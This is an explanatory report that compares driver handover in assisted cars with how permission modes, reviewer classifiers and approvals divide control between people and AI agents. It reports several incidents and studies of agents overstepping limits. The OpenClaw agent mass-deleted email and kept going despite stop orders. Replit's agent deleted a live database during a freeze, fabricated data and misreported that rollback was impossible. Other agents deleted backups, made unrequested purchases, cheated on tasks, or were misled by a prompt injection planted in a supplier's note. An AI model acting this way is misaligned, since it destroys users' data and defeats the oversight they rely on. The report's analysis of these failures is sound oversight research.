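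The last row comes from UN Regulation 171 on Level 2 driver assistance. An amended version has been in force since 26 September 2025, according to the official Spanish text, UNECE's *Reglamento n.o 171 de las Naciones Unidas* (2025). GlobalAutoRegs (2024) reports that the amendment allows the system to initiate manoeuvres and to skip some requests to put hands on the wheel. It also reports that regulators later removed references to system-initiated manoeuvres from the original version so that nobody would think it permitted them.

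Futurium's *Who Is in Control?*, a post on a European Commission discussion site, explains that the amended rule for lane changes doesn't require the driver to confirm the manoeuvre. The car must give a continuous visual warning, along with a sound or a vibration, for at least three seconds before it starts to move sideways. The driver must be able to reject or override the manoeuvre.

Three seconds is probably enough for a driver who is watching the road, as a Level 2 driver should be. In the meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues, the predicted takeover time for drivers without a visual task was 1.95 seconds. Three seconds is much too short for someone who is reading. In the lognormal curve fitted to Li's younger readers, 56% of takeovers take longer than that, though nobody had asked those readers to hurry. The driver can still object late by overriding the car during the lane change, but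 by then he is correcting a movement that has started.

Suppose that a fraction $p$ of proposed manoeuvres are wrong, that a wrong one does harm $H$, and that missing a good one costs $D$. For a driver who isn't paying attention and so never responds, a veto window is the better rule only if

$$pH < (1-p)D$$

Suppose one proposed lane change in a thousand is wrong (an invented figure) and the driver isn't paying attention. Going ahead unless he objects is then better than waiting for his approval only if the average wrong lane change is less than 999 times as bad as a missed one. It could easily be worse than that, because missing a lane change usually means just a few seconds behind a lorry. A veto window works better with an attentive driver, who stops most of the wrong lane changes and doesn't have to press anything for the good ones. Its safety therefore depends on how reliably the car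 checks that the driver is attending.

Regulators seem to recognise this. GlobalAutoRegs summarises a proposed amendment that specifies disengagement of more than two seconds in the rules on manoeuvres and would require the manufacturer to describe what the car does if the driver is disengaged during one. But another proposal, in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), would let cars travel at up to 130 kilometres an hour on "highway-like" roads without prompting drivers to hold the wheel, and a driver whose hands are off the wheel needs longer to object to a manoeuvre. GlobalAutoRegs reports that during the drafting, Norway's representative warned that hands-off driving and system-initiated manoeuvres might bring driver assistance too close to automated driving. GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* records that a UN committee adopted a further series of amendments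 to the regulation that month.

### What an acknowledgement proves

Feng (2026), in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, imagines a car approaching roadworks that prompts its driver to pause a film and look ahead. He glances at the road and replies, "I'm ready." The glance may mean that he has understood the scene, or only that he followed the prompt. The reply may express readiness, confidence in the car or a wish to cooperate.

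Feng breaks readiness into parts: where the driver looks, whether he understands what he sees, whether he means to step in, and whether he could handle the car. These develop at different speeds, as the steps of a takeover do, so evidence of one is weak evidence of another. By questioning the driver, the car also changes the behavior it then observes. A driver who looks at the blocked lane unprompted has probably noticed the problem, but one who looks because the car told him to may not have. A gaze tracker would correctly record the same glance in both cases.

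Probability gives a way to measure how much a "yes" is worth:

$$\frac{P(\text{ready}\mid\text{yes})}{P(\text{not ready}\mid\text{yes})}=\frac{P(\text{ready})}{P(\text{not ready})}\times\frac{P(\text{yes}\mid\text{ready})}{P(\text{yes}\mid\text{not ready})}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of drivers are ready when the car asks if they are. Ready drivers say yes 98% of the time, and unready drivers say yes 70% of the time. A "yes" raises the chance that a driver is ready from 80% to only 85%. If the car instead asks which of three lanes is open, ready drivers might answer correctly 95% of the time, and unready drivers a third of the time, by guessing. A correct answer raises the chance that a driver is ready to 92%.

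The better question takes time and attention that the driver may need for the road. Feng argues that a question is worth asking only if the improvement in the driving decision outweighs that burden, and that the car must stay safe while it waits and have a plan for an ambiguous answer or none. The paper analyzes earlier research and reports no experiment, so nobody yet knows how well such a dialogue would work. Feng cites a test-track study in which conversation changed how sleepy the drivers felt and how engaged they looked, but the study did not resolve whether they then took over any better.

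Checks on hands and eyes are useful because they don't interrupt the driver, but they are weaker evidence of readiness than they seem. A hand on the wheel shows that the driver could steer soon, but not that he knows he has to, as the two Gothenburg drivers demonstrated when they answered a takeover request by moving their hands. A gaze check can catch a driver who looks away for too long, but not one who is looking ahead and thinking about something else. Both checks are probably best used to detect that a driver isn't ready, such as when his eyes are on his lap, which is enough information for the car to keep control.

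### When acknowledging becomes a habit

The FAA wants its exchange to become a habit, so that pilots still use it when they're busy or frightened. The Predator pilot might have kept his engine running if matching the levers had been a habit. But repetition can also teach drivers to say "yes" without thinking, so that those who aren't ready become as likely to say it as those who are. The last fraction in the formula then approaches 1, and a "yes" leaves the chance of readiness at the original 80%.

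In a cockpit, the instructor can check the student's answer against what he does next, by watching his hands and feeling how the aircraft moves. A train driver's press is weaker evidence that he has control. Because the press also releases the brake, a driver could easily learn to do it just to stop the braking.

To overrule a failed range check on train data, an ETCS driver has to hold the "Yes" button for two seconds, according to the European Railway Agency's *Other procedures (OTH)*. The hold prevents a stray tap from confirming the data and gives the driver a moment to reconsider, but drivers can learn to do it without reading, as they can with a single press.

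Frequent requests for confirmation strengthen the habit of answering without thinking. The second mate of the Jack Edwards told investigators that the steering system produced "dozens" of alarms a day and that important ones were hard to pick out. Shipyard workers had told the crew that the alarms were normal. A person who approves an AI agent's actions all day may stop reading the requests for the same reason. A system encourages this habit less if it asks for confirmation only when the answer could change what it does next.

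## How control is divided between people and AI agents today

Companies that make AI agents have begun asking people for confirmation less often. Until August 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, normally asked for a person's approval before running most commands. Now a second AI model reviews them by default. One reason, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), is that users approved 97% of the requests, which suggested that many weren't reading them.

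In a car, the driver steers, the automation steers, or they share the wheel. With a current AI agent, the decision on a given action may fall to the person, the agent, a reviewing model or a rule in a settings file. Which of these decides depends largely on the permission mode, a setting that fixes what the agent may do without asking. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 US adults for *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*. Respondents often favoured letting an agent do much of the work while a person kept oversight or the final say.

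### A coding task

Suppose a developer wants Claude Code to rebuild the login page of an online shop. Under the rules that Anthropic documents, her task could go like this:

1. She gives the instruction and adds "don't push", meaning that the agent must not send its changes to the team's shared copy of the code. So far, all the authority is hers.
2. She has chosen plan mode, so the agent reads the code and writes a plan but can't edit the source files. She can change the plan in a text editor. When she approves it, she also picks the next mode: manual, in which she reviews each edit, or auto.
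3. She picks auto, and a permission check now precedes each action. Her own written rules generally come first, so an action she has banned fails at once. Most reading and editing inside the project folder needs no review. Nearly everything else goes to the reviewing model, called the classifier. It sees her messages and the proposed action but not the text of web pages, so a malicious page can't address it directly.
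4. The agent rewrites the page and runs the tests. Nobody approves the individual edits.
5. Work pauses if she presses Escape. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in the session, Claude Code goes back to asking her.
6. She corrects a line by hand. The permission mode stays the same, because it governs only what the agent may do. Her edit has some protection: before a command that would discard uncommitted work, Claude Code checks for such work and shows the classifier what it found.
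7. She tells the agent to carry on. If repeated blocks caused the pause, approving the one waiting action also turns automatic review back on.

She can also return to an earlier version of the code, since Claude Code saves one before each message she sends. According to Anthropic, it tracks the changes its file-editing tools make. She can therefore restore the old login page, but she can't recall an email the agent has sent.

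Some of these transfers are easy to make by accident. Shift+Tab normally cycles through the permission modes, but when a plan is waiting for approval, the same key approves it. If the developer presses it to leave plan mode just as the plan appears, she approves something she hasn't read, and the agent starts editing. Word processors caused the same kind of mode error decades ago. Anthropic advises pressing Escape first, which helps only if she has noticed the plan.

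The same mode name can also cover two different rules. Plan mode normally blocks edits to the source files. But if the user started the terminal session with the option to bypass permission checks, the agent still has instructions not to edit, but an edit it attempts will usually go through.

Instructions alone can fail to stop an agent from acting when it should only be planning. Kumar, Dutta and colleagues built a plan mode for a spreadsheet agent at Microsoft (*Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, 2026). In early versions, a single agent had instructions for both planning and carrying out the plan, and it sometimes tried to edit the spreadsheet while planning. They replaced it with two agents and gave the planner no editing tools. Users could also run a plan up to a chosen step and check the result before continuing.

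It's less clear that approving a plan improves the work. In a study with 24 people, Kumar and colleagues found that plan mode reduced the back-and-forth after the first result and people liked it better, but the finished spreadsheets were about the same. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts. Users may read plans more carefully, or plans may contain more to disagree with.

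### Who reviews the action

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, separates two controls that permission modes often combine. According to OpenAI, the sandbox determines what Codex can technically do, such as which folders it can write to, and the approval policy determines when it must ask for approval. This is similar to the distinction between ability and authority, except that the sandbox limits only technical access and doesn't address whether Codex has good judgement.

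Users answer approval requests by default, but they can choose a reviewer agent to do it instead. The reviewer considers only actions that need approval, mostly those that would cross the sandbox boundary. OpenAI uses a separate agent because an agent trying to finish a task has a reason to treat approval as another obstacle.

OpenAI reports that with this setting on, Codex stops for a person about 200 times less often and the reviewer approves around 99% of the requests it receives. That approval rate is weak evidence about the quality of the review, because most requests are probably harmless and a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them. Anthropic nonetheless took a 97% rate among its human users as a sign of reflexive clicking. A better test is to plant dangerous requests and count how many are blocked. In Anthropic's own trial, the classifier blocked 89% of them.

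### A browser task

Suppose a man asks ChatGPT to find a cheaper plan with his electricity supplier and switch him to it. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes an agent with its own browser on a remote computer. By default, the agent asks before opening a new website. It pauses at the supplier's sign-in page, where he types his password into a form that hides the password from the model. The agent then works in his account, even if he turns off his phone.

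The agent should ask him again before it switches the contract, because OpenAI designed it to seek confirmation for actions that are hard to reverse or that commit the user to something. Permission to open a site doesn't cover these actions. If he doesn't reply, the task stays paused. The older ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI has since withdrawn, could sometimes go ahead without the feedback it had asked for, according to AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*.

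The man can also take over the remote browser. The agent invites him to do so if it gets stuck. Otherwise he asks for control in the chat and has to wait for the agent to send a link, whereas a driver can take over from the automation directly by turning the wheel.

The help page doesn't explain how he hands control back. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, the withdrawn agent tried to continue from where it had stopped, but sometimes had to restart the run or ask the user to take over again. It took no screenshots while the user had control, which protected passwords but meant the agent had to work out afterwards what the user had changed. The Predator pilot likewise inherited a setting he didn't expect when he changed consoles.

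Anthropic's browser extension works in the user's own Chrome, where he is already signed in to his accounts. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes the extension's strictest setting, "Manually approve", in two different ways. It first says that the user approves each action before the agent takes it. Further down, it says that he approves a plan and a list of websites, after which the agent works on its own and stops only for sensitive steps or departures from the plan. A user who relied on the first description would expect far more approval requests than he gets. No mode allows the agent to make purchases.

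### What the user sees

In Claude Code, a status bar label such as "auto mode on" shows who reviews risky actions, but not whether an agent is acting at that moment. The ChatGPT desktop app has a similar menu of permission modes. According to OpenAI's *权限* ("Permissions"), turning on an extra mode in the app's settings only adds it to the menu and does not change existing chats.

The Claude extension for Chrome shows where the agent is working by putting its tabs in a group with its own colour, as Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome* explains, and it can notify the user when the agent finishes or needs them. Dragging another tab into the group gives the agent access to that page. This is quick and visible, but a user who is only tidying tabs could give the agent access by accident.

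The ChatGPT cloud browser reports its progress in the conversation. Microsoft's Cowork agent, which shares its name with one of Anthropic's, browses in a hidden tab. Microsoft says the agent pauses and brings the tab to the front when it reaches a CAPTCHA or an expired sign-in. A tab that suddenly appears is probably a better takeover signal than a changed label. But while the tab is hidden, the user has to rely on the conversation to know what the agent is doing.

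### Stopping an agent and replacing it

*On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (Feng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examines the interfaces of 22 agents and distinguishes two ways for a person to step in. An interruption pauses or stops the agent. In a takeover, the person also starts doing the work, either in the agent's browser or by completing a step of its plan.

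When an agent is interrupted during an action, it might abort the action or finish the current step first, and either choice can leave something to clean up. For example, if a user presses stop after an agent has issued 40 of 100 refunds, a person who takes over needs to know which 40 went out to avoid refunding some customers twice.

Feng and colleagues argue that regulators should consider requiring such controls, so that companies can't quietly remove them. Their study catalogues interfaces but doesn't test people using them, so it can't show whether a user would find the stop button in time or understand what had stopped.

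### Five agents under test

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) checked whether permission settings work as labeled. In late May and early June 2026, they set up five agents from Anthropic and OpenAI with test accounts. Where permissions were available, they gave the agents access to a Gmail account or a folder, tried tasks under each setting, then withdrew access and tried again.

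| Agent | What the user could set | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Claude chatbot | "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" | It created an email draft without asking under "Needs approval" |
| Claude Cowork, a desktop agent | Access to folders | Old sessions kept their access, with no way in the app to revoke it |
| ChatGPT, chat mode | Approval of each action | It always asked, and users couldn't approve in advance |
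| ChatGPT, agent mode | Nothing, for its remote browser | It opened Gmail without asking |
| Codex | Review by the user or by a reviewer agent | Automatic review was off by default and covered all tools or none |

The first result is the most troubling. The browser's log marked the draft as needing no approval, and the researchers reproduced the behaviour at least three times. When asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from the request, but this is weak evidence about the cause because a model's account of its own behaviour can be wrong. An unsent draft does little harm, and the user had asked for an email. Still, anyone who trusted the label was wrong about which actions would wait for their approval, which is essentially mode confusion.

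The finding about ChatGPT's agent mode seems to conflict with OpenAI's description, in which the agent asks for confirmation before high-impact actions. Both can be right if the agent asked when it judged an action important, but users could not set the rule for when it asked.

Michael and Roesner conclude that commercial agents push users towards either constant approvals or an automatic reviewer that they can barely see or control. They were the only testers and couldn't inspect the agents' code, so the study doesn't show how often ordinary users run into these problems. Some of the study is already out of date. Agent mode is gone, and its successor asks before visiting new sites. The general conclusion is less dated, since Anthropic has moved its default from constant approvals towards automatic review. Anthropic announced in October that most of its other apps would follow.

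### Where the comparison with driving breaks down

Some older browser agents had a "watch mode", which let them work on sensitive sites only while the user supervised. Feng and colleagues compare this to the rule that Tesla drivers keep their hands on the wheel, and note that a person can satisfy either requirement without paying attention. The two systems are also similar in that both have modes and rely on a human supervisor, who can lose track of what the machine is doing.

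But a driver's authority over steering fits on a single scale, the weight $\lambda$. An agent's authority is more like a table, with an entry for each resource $r$ and each kind of action $a$:

$$A(r,a)\in\{\text{forbidden},\ \text{ask the person},\ \text{ask a reviewer},\ \text{free}\}$$

If the table covers five resources, such as a mailbox and a code repository, and three kinds of action (read, change and delete), it has 15 entries and $4^{15}$ possible arrangements, or about a billion. Most would never occur in practice, but one status-bar label still can't describe them all, and a user who thinks of the agent as "on" or "off" will often be wrong. The entries can also overlap. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* warns that restricting what the agent does in an app doesn't necessarily restrict the information it retrieves from synced data.

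When a person and an AI agent both rewrite a paragraph, one version may overwrite the other. Their inputs don't blend the way a driver's and an automated steering system's can.

A driver also supervises one car, usually from inside it. An AI agent, by contrast, can start other agents and run for hours while the person supervising it sleeps. Someone who comes back after lunch can reach the controls in a second but needs longer to find out what has happened. They may also need to stop one agent and leave three others running.

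People can set some permissions in ordinary sentences. If a developer tells Claude Code "don't push", a classifier blocks any push until she lifts the ban, even if the agent decides that any conditions she set have been met. Approvals have to be specific. Telling the agent "you can force-push", which means overwriting the shared history of the code, isn't enough unless she also names what makes the action dangerous, such as the branch. The classifier rereads the conversation each time, so her instruction can be lost when the software condenses a long conversation. Anthropic recommends a written rule for anyone who needs a guarantee.

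The last difference favours agents, because they can usually pause safely. An agent that stops before paying a bill leaves the money where it was, while a car that stops on a motorway may be hit from behind. Claude Code uses this when the agent tries to delete something as important as the user's home folder. Even in auto mode, the terminal asks the user, counts down from two minutes, and refuses the deletion if he doesn't answer. That is 12 times the ten seconds the UN allows drivers, and it doesn't matter much if he needs longer, because nothing is deleted unless he agrees.

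Some pauses are harmful, though. If an agent has taken a shop offline to move its database, pausing halfway keeps the shop closed. The safe fallback state therefore depends on the step the agent has reached.

These differences sort the driving evidence roughly as follows:

| Finding from driving or aviation | Use for AI agents |
|---|---|
| People lose track of modes, even after an introduction | Very likely carries over, since agents have more settings and their labels can mislead |
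| Comparing a mode diagram with the user's mental model exposes traps | Carries over to any agent with documented modes |
| A "yes" is weak evidence of readiness | Carries over, because the probability argument doesn't depend on a car |
| Sound and vibration speed up a takeover | Needs new tests, since the person may be nowhere near the device |
| Holding something or reading delays a takeover | Needs new tests of how long people take to catch up after hours away |
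| Takeover times of about three seconds and a ten-second budget | The numbers don't apply |
| Particular torque thresholds for the steering wheel | The numbers don't apply, but the trade-off between accidental and resisted takeovers does |

An accidental pause usually wastes only a little of the user's time, so stopping an agent should take almost no effort. Giving it more authority can wait for a deliberate decision. Claude Code users can easily stop the agent by pressing Escape. But pressing Shift+Tab can move a session into auto mode without a confirmation prompt, which makes handing over control about as easy as taking it back.

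For the findings that need new tests, a useful experiment would be to bring people back to a running agent after ten minutes, two hours or a night, and time how long they take to say correctly what the agent has done, what is still running and what the agent can do next without asking. Timing only their first click would repeat a weakness of many driving studies.

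## How an AI agent's authority changes without the person knowing

An agent may be able to do things without asking that it could not do an hour earlier, even though its user has changed no settings. Its authority depends on its settings and accounts, but also on what the user has told it. Let $P$ be the set of actions that the software would currently let the agent take, and $I$ the set that the user intends to allow. The trouble lies in the difference:

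$$P \setminus I = \text{actions that the software permits and the user does not want}$$

When an agent's access allows actions its user doesn't want, only the agent's understanding of the user's wishes keeps it from taking them. For example, an agent with full access to a mailbox can delete email even if its user wants it only to suggest deletions.

When an agent takes an unwanted action, the cause may be ambiguity or disobedience. It is ambiguity if the agent doesn't have the rule or if the user's words and settings leave room for doubt, and disobedience if the agent has a clear rule and breaks it, for whatever reason. Better signals can resolve ambiguity, but they do little to stop an agent from breaking a rule it already has.

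An agent's authority can change silently by five routes:

| Route | What happens | What the user still believes |
|---|---|---|
| Lost restriction | A rule drops out of the text the agent works from | The rule is in force |
| Unnoticed mode | A setting changes, or outlasts its purpose | The agent has the access she last chose |
| Stretched approval | A "yes" to one action ends up covering others | She approved only what she saw |
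| Misread remark | The agent treats ordinary words as consent | She hasn't decided yet |
| Inherited authority | A second agent receives the first one's permissions | Her restrictions bind every agent on the task |

### A taxonomy of 695 incidents

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, classified 695 incidents in which something went wrong between people and AI agents. They searched the 3,754 records that two public AI incident databases held on 17 June 2026 for those involving agents. They then checked 950 candidates against the linked news reports and dropped 255, for example because the product wasn't an agent or nothing had failed. Their definition of an agent is broad and includes chatbots and voice assistants.

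Two of the researchers described what broke down in each of 200 incidents and grouped similar descriptions into categories. After more than sixteen rounds of revision, 12 failure modes remained, divided into three stages. The researchers also coded an agent's autonomy as low if a person was involved in each of its contributions, and high if the agent took the lead.

| Stage | Failure mode | Incidents | High autonomy |
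|---|---|---|---|
| During interaction | Unclear agent role | 88 | 25 |
| | Unclear provenance of information | 224 | 40 |
| | Limited visibility | 38 | 19 |
| | Insufficient control | 81 | 36 |
| | Boundary violation | 261 | 91 |
| When wrong | Failure goes undetected | 152 | 38 |
| | No timely intervention | 60 | 54 |
| | Intervention or handoff failure | 42 | 17 |
| | No effective repair | 42 | 20 |
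| Over time | Accumulated behavioural drift | 56 | 13 |
| | Overextension of delegated authority | 44 | 28 |
| | Unhealthy dependency | 54 | 5 |

One incident can involve several failure modes, so the counts add up to 1,142. The largest category, boundary violation, covers agents that went further than the user understood she had delegated. It includes more than silent changes of authority. In one case, an image generator lightened an Asian student's skin when she asked for a more professional headshot. The counts also reflect what journalists and database editors chose to record. When the researchers checked 280 records that their search had excluded, 23 belonged in the collection, which suggests that the search missed about 230 in all. All 23 fit the existing categories.

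The taxonomy sorts failures by what people could see, stop or undo, so it doesn't separate ambiguity from disobedience. Its "insufficient control" category includes both a case where a man couldn't turn off his blaring Alexa speaker from his phone and one where an agent broke an explicit ban. Telling ambiguity from disobedience requires knowing what information the agent had when it acted.

### A restriction drops out of the agent's working context

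A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a long session approaches the limit, the software usually has a model summarise the work so far, discards the original text, and continues from the summary. Engineers call this compaction. If the summary leaves out a rule, the agent no longer has it, although the user can still scroll up and read it.

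Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, lost part of her email in February 2026 while using an AI agent called OpenClaw. She had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The same request had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. She believes her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which made the agent lose her instruction.

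The agent began deleting messages in bulk. Yue's screenshot shows her asking at 6:00 pm what it was doing, then writing "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she couldn't stop the agent from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini and killed all the processes on it. Accounts of the damage differ. Goldman (2026) reports in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while Wang, Zhu and colleagues put the loss at more than 200 emails.

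Yue's diagnosis is plausible, and it explains why the problem didn't appear in the test inbox. But the summary that would prove it doesn't seem to be public. Yue had also removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files, but said she might have missed one, and a leftover instruction could have contributed to the deletions. The agent later acknowledged violating her instructions, but she may have reminded it of the rule by then, so this doesn't show that it had the rule while it was deleting.

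If Yue is right, the deletions began through ambiguity, because the agent no longer had a rule to break. Her orders to stop, however, were clear, and they failed either because the agent disregarded them or because they didn't reach the model in time. A notice that the rule was gone might have prevented the first deletion, but it would not have made the order "STOP OPENCLAW" work.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, turned the case into an experiment. They gave an agent built on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, a mailbox and much the same rule. After compaction, they sent a message such as "continue", which didn't authorise any deletions. The agent deleted nothing in 100 sessions before compaction, but it deleted email in 30 of the 100 afterwards. Their figures allow a breakdown by whether the rule survived:

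| After compaction | Sessions | Sessions with unapproved deletions |
|---|---|---|
| Summary lost the rule | 75 | 28 (37%) |
| Summary kept the rule | 25 | 2 (8%) |
| User restated the rule (separate run) | 100 | 13 (13%) |

The first two rows add up to the overall rate:

$$P(\text{deletion}) = 0.75\times 0.37 + 0.25\times 0.08 \approx 0.30$$

Nearly all of that comes from the lost rule. Yet restating the rule removed only 17 of the 30 failures. In the other 13 sessions, the agent could see the rule and deleted email anyway. Some of this apparent disobedience may still be due to ambiguity, because a summary could describe the task as deleting email, and an agent waiting to be told to act might take "continue" as permission.

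In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave each of seven models a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, then enough other work to trigger compaction of the context into a summary, and finally a request that would break the rule. The models never broke the rule while it was still in view, but they broke it 30% of the time after compaction. For five of the models, a separate AI judge checked whether the summaries had kept the rule. Those models broke it 0% of the time when it had been kept and 38% of the time when it had not. Chen deliberately made the summaries very short, so the 30% figure isn't an estimate for ordinary use.

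A user would find it hard to guess two of Chen's results. Compaction did not weaken a rule in the system message, the standing instructions that many agents exempt from compaction. When the same rule was given as a user instruction, agents broke it 50 percentage points more often after compaction. The model that wrote the summary also mattered. Agents running on GLM-5.1 broke the rules 7% of the time when GLM-5.1 wrote the summary and 53% when a DeepSeek model did. Testing how carefully an agent follows a rule is therefore a poor way to predict whether it will still follow the rule after compaction.

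In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to find 269 constraints that users had set before compaction in 44 real coding sessions. The next summary kept 81% of them. It lost 6% of the instructions about what to build, 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. This is probably because an agent can rediscover what it is building from its own files, whereas an instruction like "don't touch the payment code" may exist only in the conversation.

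If a "don't touch" rule has a 63% chance of surviving each compaction, and each is independent of the last, its chance of surviving three is

$$0.63^3 \approx 0.25$$

That may be too pessimistic, since a rule that survives one summary may be the kind that summaries tend to keep. Wang, Zhang and colleagues found that rules survived much less often, 17% of the time on average, but they mostly tested smaller open-weight models and often planted the rule in a string of unrelated conversations.

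Lost rules don't explain every violation in a long session. Salle and colleagues also ran agents that had to rebuild a program without copying the original or using the internet. Summaries dropped about one of the agents' three rules at the first compaction and nearly two by the tenth. But the agents began cheating before the first compaction, when they still had all three rules.

### The Replit deletion

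In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database against its user's instructions, including data on more than 1,200 executives. The user was Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, who was trying out the service. His project was under a "code and action freeze" (Fortune, 2025), and he had told the agent not to change code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). Lemkin said the agent also fabricated reports and user data (SFist, 2025). It told him that a rollback was impossible, but he tried one and recovered the data (Vanlightly).

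The deletion was a breach of a clear instruction, not a silent change of authority. Lemkin had given the order repeatedly, and the agent later acknowledged a directive to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". The agent attributed the deletion to panic, but its account is weak evidence of the actual cause. Without a record of the agent's context when it ran the command, it remains possible that the instruction had been lost, but no published evidence suggests it was.

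Lemkin may still have misunderstood what a freeze was. The word suggests a system that refuses changes, and this one evidently did not. He had reduced $I$ to almost nothing, while $P$ still included deleting the database. A display that showed this would have corrected his belief, and he might then have cut off the agent's access, though the display would not have made the agent obey.

### A mode changes or outlasts its purpose

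*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes a coding agent in which plan mode is only one of the settings that limit what it can do. Another sets how much it may do without approval, and some permissions persist once the user has granted them. The user therefore has to keep track of the mode, the approval level and earlier grants, any of which may have changed since she last looked. Bui reports no incident in which someone lost track of these.

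Software can announce a change of mode when it happens, but when a mode or permission stays on too long, there is no particular moment to announce. Michael and Roesner found, for example, that old Claude Cowork sessions kept their access to folders. Similarly, Microsoft's Copilot continued to return content from more than 20,000 GitHub repositories after their owners had made them private or deleted them, because copies remained in a cache. The owners had good reason to think that they had ended Copilot's access.

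An Alexa speaker in Portland, Oregon, switched from standby to recording without its owners noticing. It then sent a recording of the couple's private conversation to one of the husband's employees. They found out only when the employee told them. Wang, Zhu and colleagues include this case in their collection.

Neither case looks like disobedience. The couple had given no order for the speaker to break, and the settings change made by the owners in the Copilot case apparently didn't reach the cached copies. Better signals could help in both cases, from the speaker to the couple and from the owners to the cache.

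### An approval reaches further than the person meant

An approval can permit more than the person intended, either because the software applies it again or because the approved action does more than the person realised. In one of the taxonomy's cases, a coding agent working on a routine task for a company called PocketOS used an access token that someone had issued for managing internet domains. The token also allowed changes to live data, and the agent used it to delete the company's database and backups in about nine seconds.

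The token is a clear case of ambiguity, because whoever issued it for domains also granted the power to delete the database, with nothing to indicate this. But the agent later conceded that it had "violated every principle I was given". If that was accurate, the agent also disobeyed, and a clearer label on the token would have fixed only part of the problem.

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied how software practitioners handle permission requests. They interviewed 18 people between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115 to check the patterns they had found. Practitioners mostly understood agents through what they could observe and review, such as outputs and logs, and were less sure what happened out of view. Their decisions depended on the risk and scope of the action, whether it fitted the task, how well they knew the agent, and where it was running.

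An approval is tied to the circumstances in which it was given. A developer who lets an agent delete files in a test folder on Monday hasn't approved deleting anything from the customer database on Thursday. Salerno and colleagues conclude that permission systems should distinguish what an agent is allowed to do from what the user intended, and should not treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, since they may reflect fatigue. Refusals can also be misread. A user who rejects one command may mean to rule out the whole approach, while the agent takes it as a reason to try a different command. The study relies on people's accounts of their own habits, so it can't show how often agents apply approvals too broadly in practice.

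In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond the task. Some approved each action, some left the decisions to an AI reviewer, and some wrote standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of consequence, such as spending money.

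The standing rules worked worst, blocking 20 percentage points less overreach than approving each action did, but silent reuse of old permissions was only a small part of the reason. Among participants with standing rules, 148 of 245 overreaching actions went through. Only 15 of those ran automatically under an "allow" rule, and participants approved the other 133 when prompted. They had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask," which postponed most decisions until the agent was already working.

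A person can also explicitly approve something they have forbidden when every step looks harmless. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". Text in a supplier's note misleads the agent into copying raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is approved, sending is allowed and the file name is ordinary, so the user agrees, and the auditor receives the raw rows against her original instruction.

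The researchers asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, including some that were unsafe only because of earlier steps. Each person used one of four displays:

| What the display showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
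| Details, the user's original rule and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

More information clearly helped, but it is uncertain whether arranging it around the consequence helped further. The adjusted improvement over the full log was 7.9 points, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point improvement to a 3.8-point worsening. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, the volunteers did equally badly with both displays, making 7 unsafe approvals out of 30 with each. Real users would probably do worse than these volunteers, since they rarely see an unsafe request and have less reason to look for one.

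Both kinds of failure occur in the invoice example. The agent broke a clear rule when it copied the raw rows, and the prompt then hid this from the person who could have stopped it. A better display would give her a chance to catch the violation, but it wouldn't keep the agent from attempting it.

### An ordinary remark counts as permission

Wang, Zhu and colleagues describe a journalist who asked Operator, an earlier OpenAI browser agent, to find cheap eggs in his neighbourhood. It bought a dozen for about $31 and charged his card. He hadn't told it not to buy any, and in everyday English "find me some eggs" can mean "get me some". The purchase resulted mostly from this ambiguity, though a request to find cheap eggs is more naturally read as a request for information.

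Agents have to read between the lines to be useful, since nobody wants to spell out every step. How sure an agent should be depends on what a mistake would cost. Suppose $p$ is the probability that the user's remark really does mean "go ahead", $b$ is the benefit of not having to ask, and $h$ is the harm of acting wrongly. Acting without asking is better only if

$$pb > (1-p)h, \qquad\text{or}\qquad p > \frac{h}{b+h}$$

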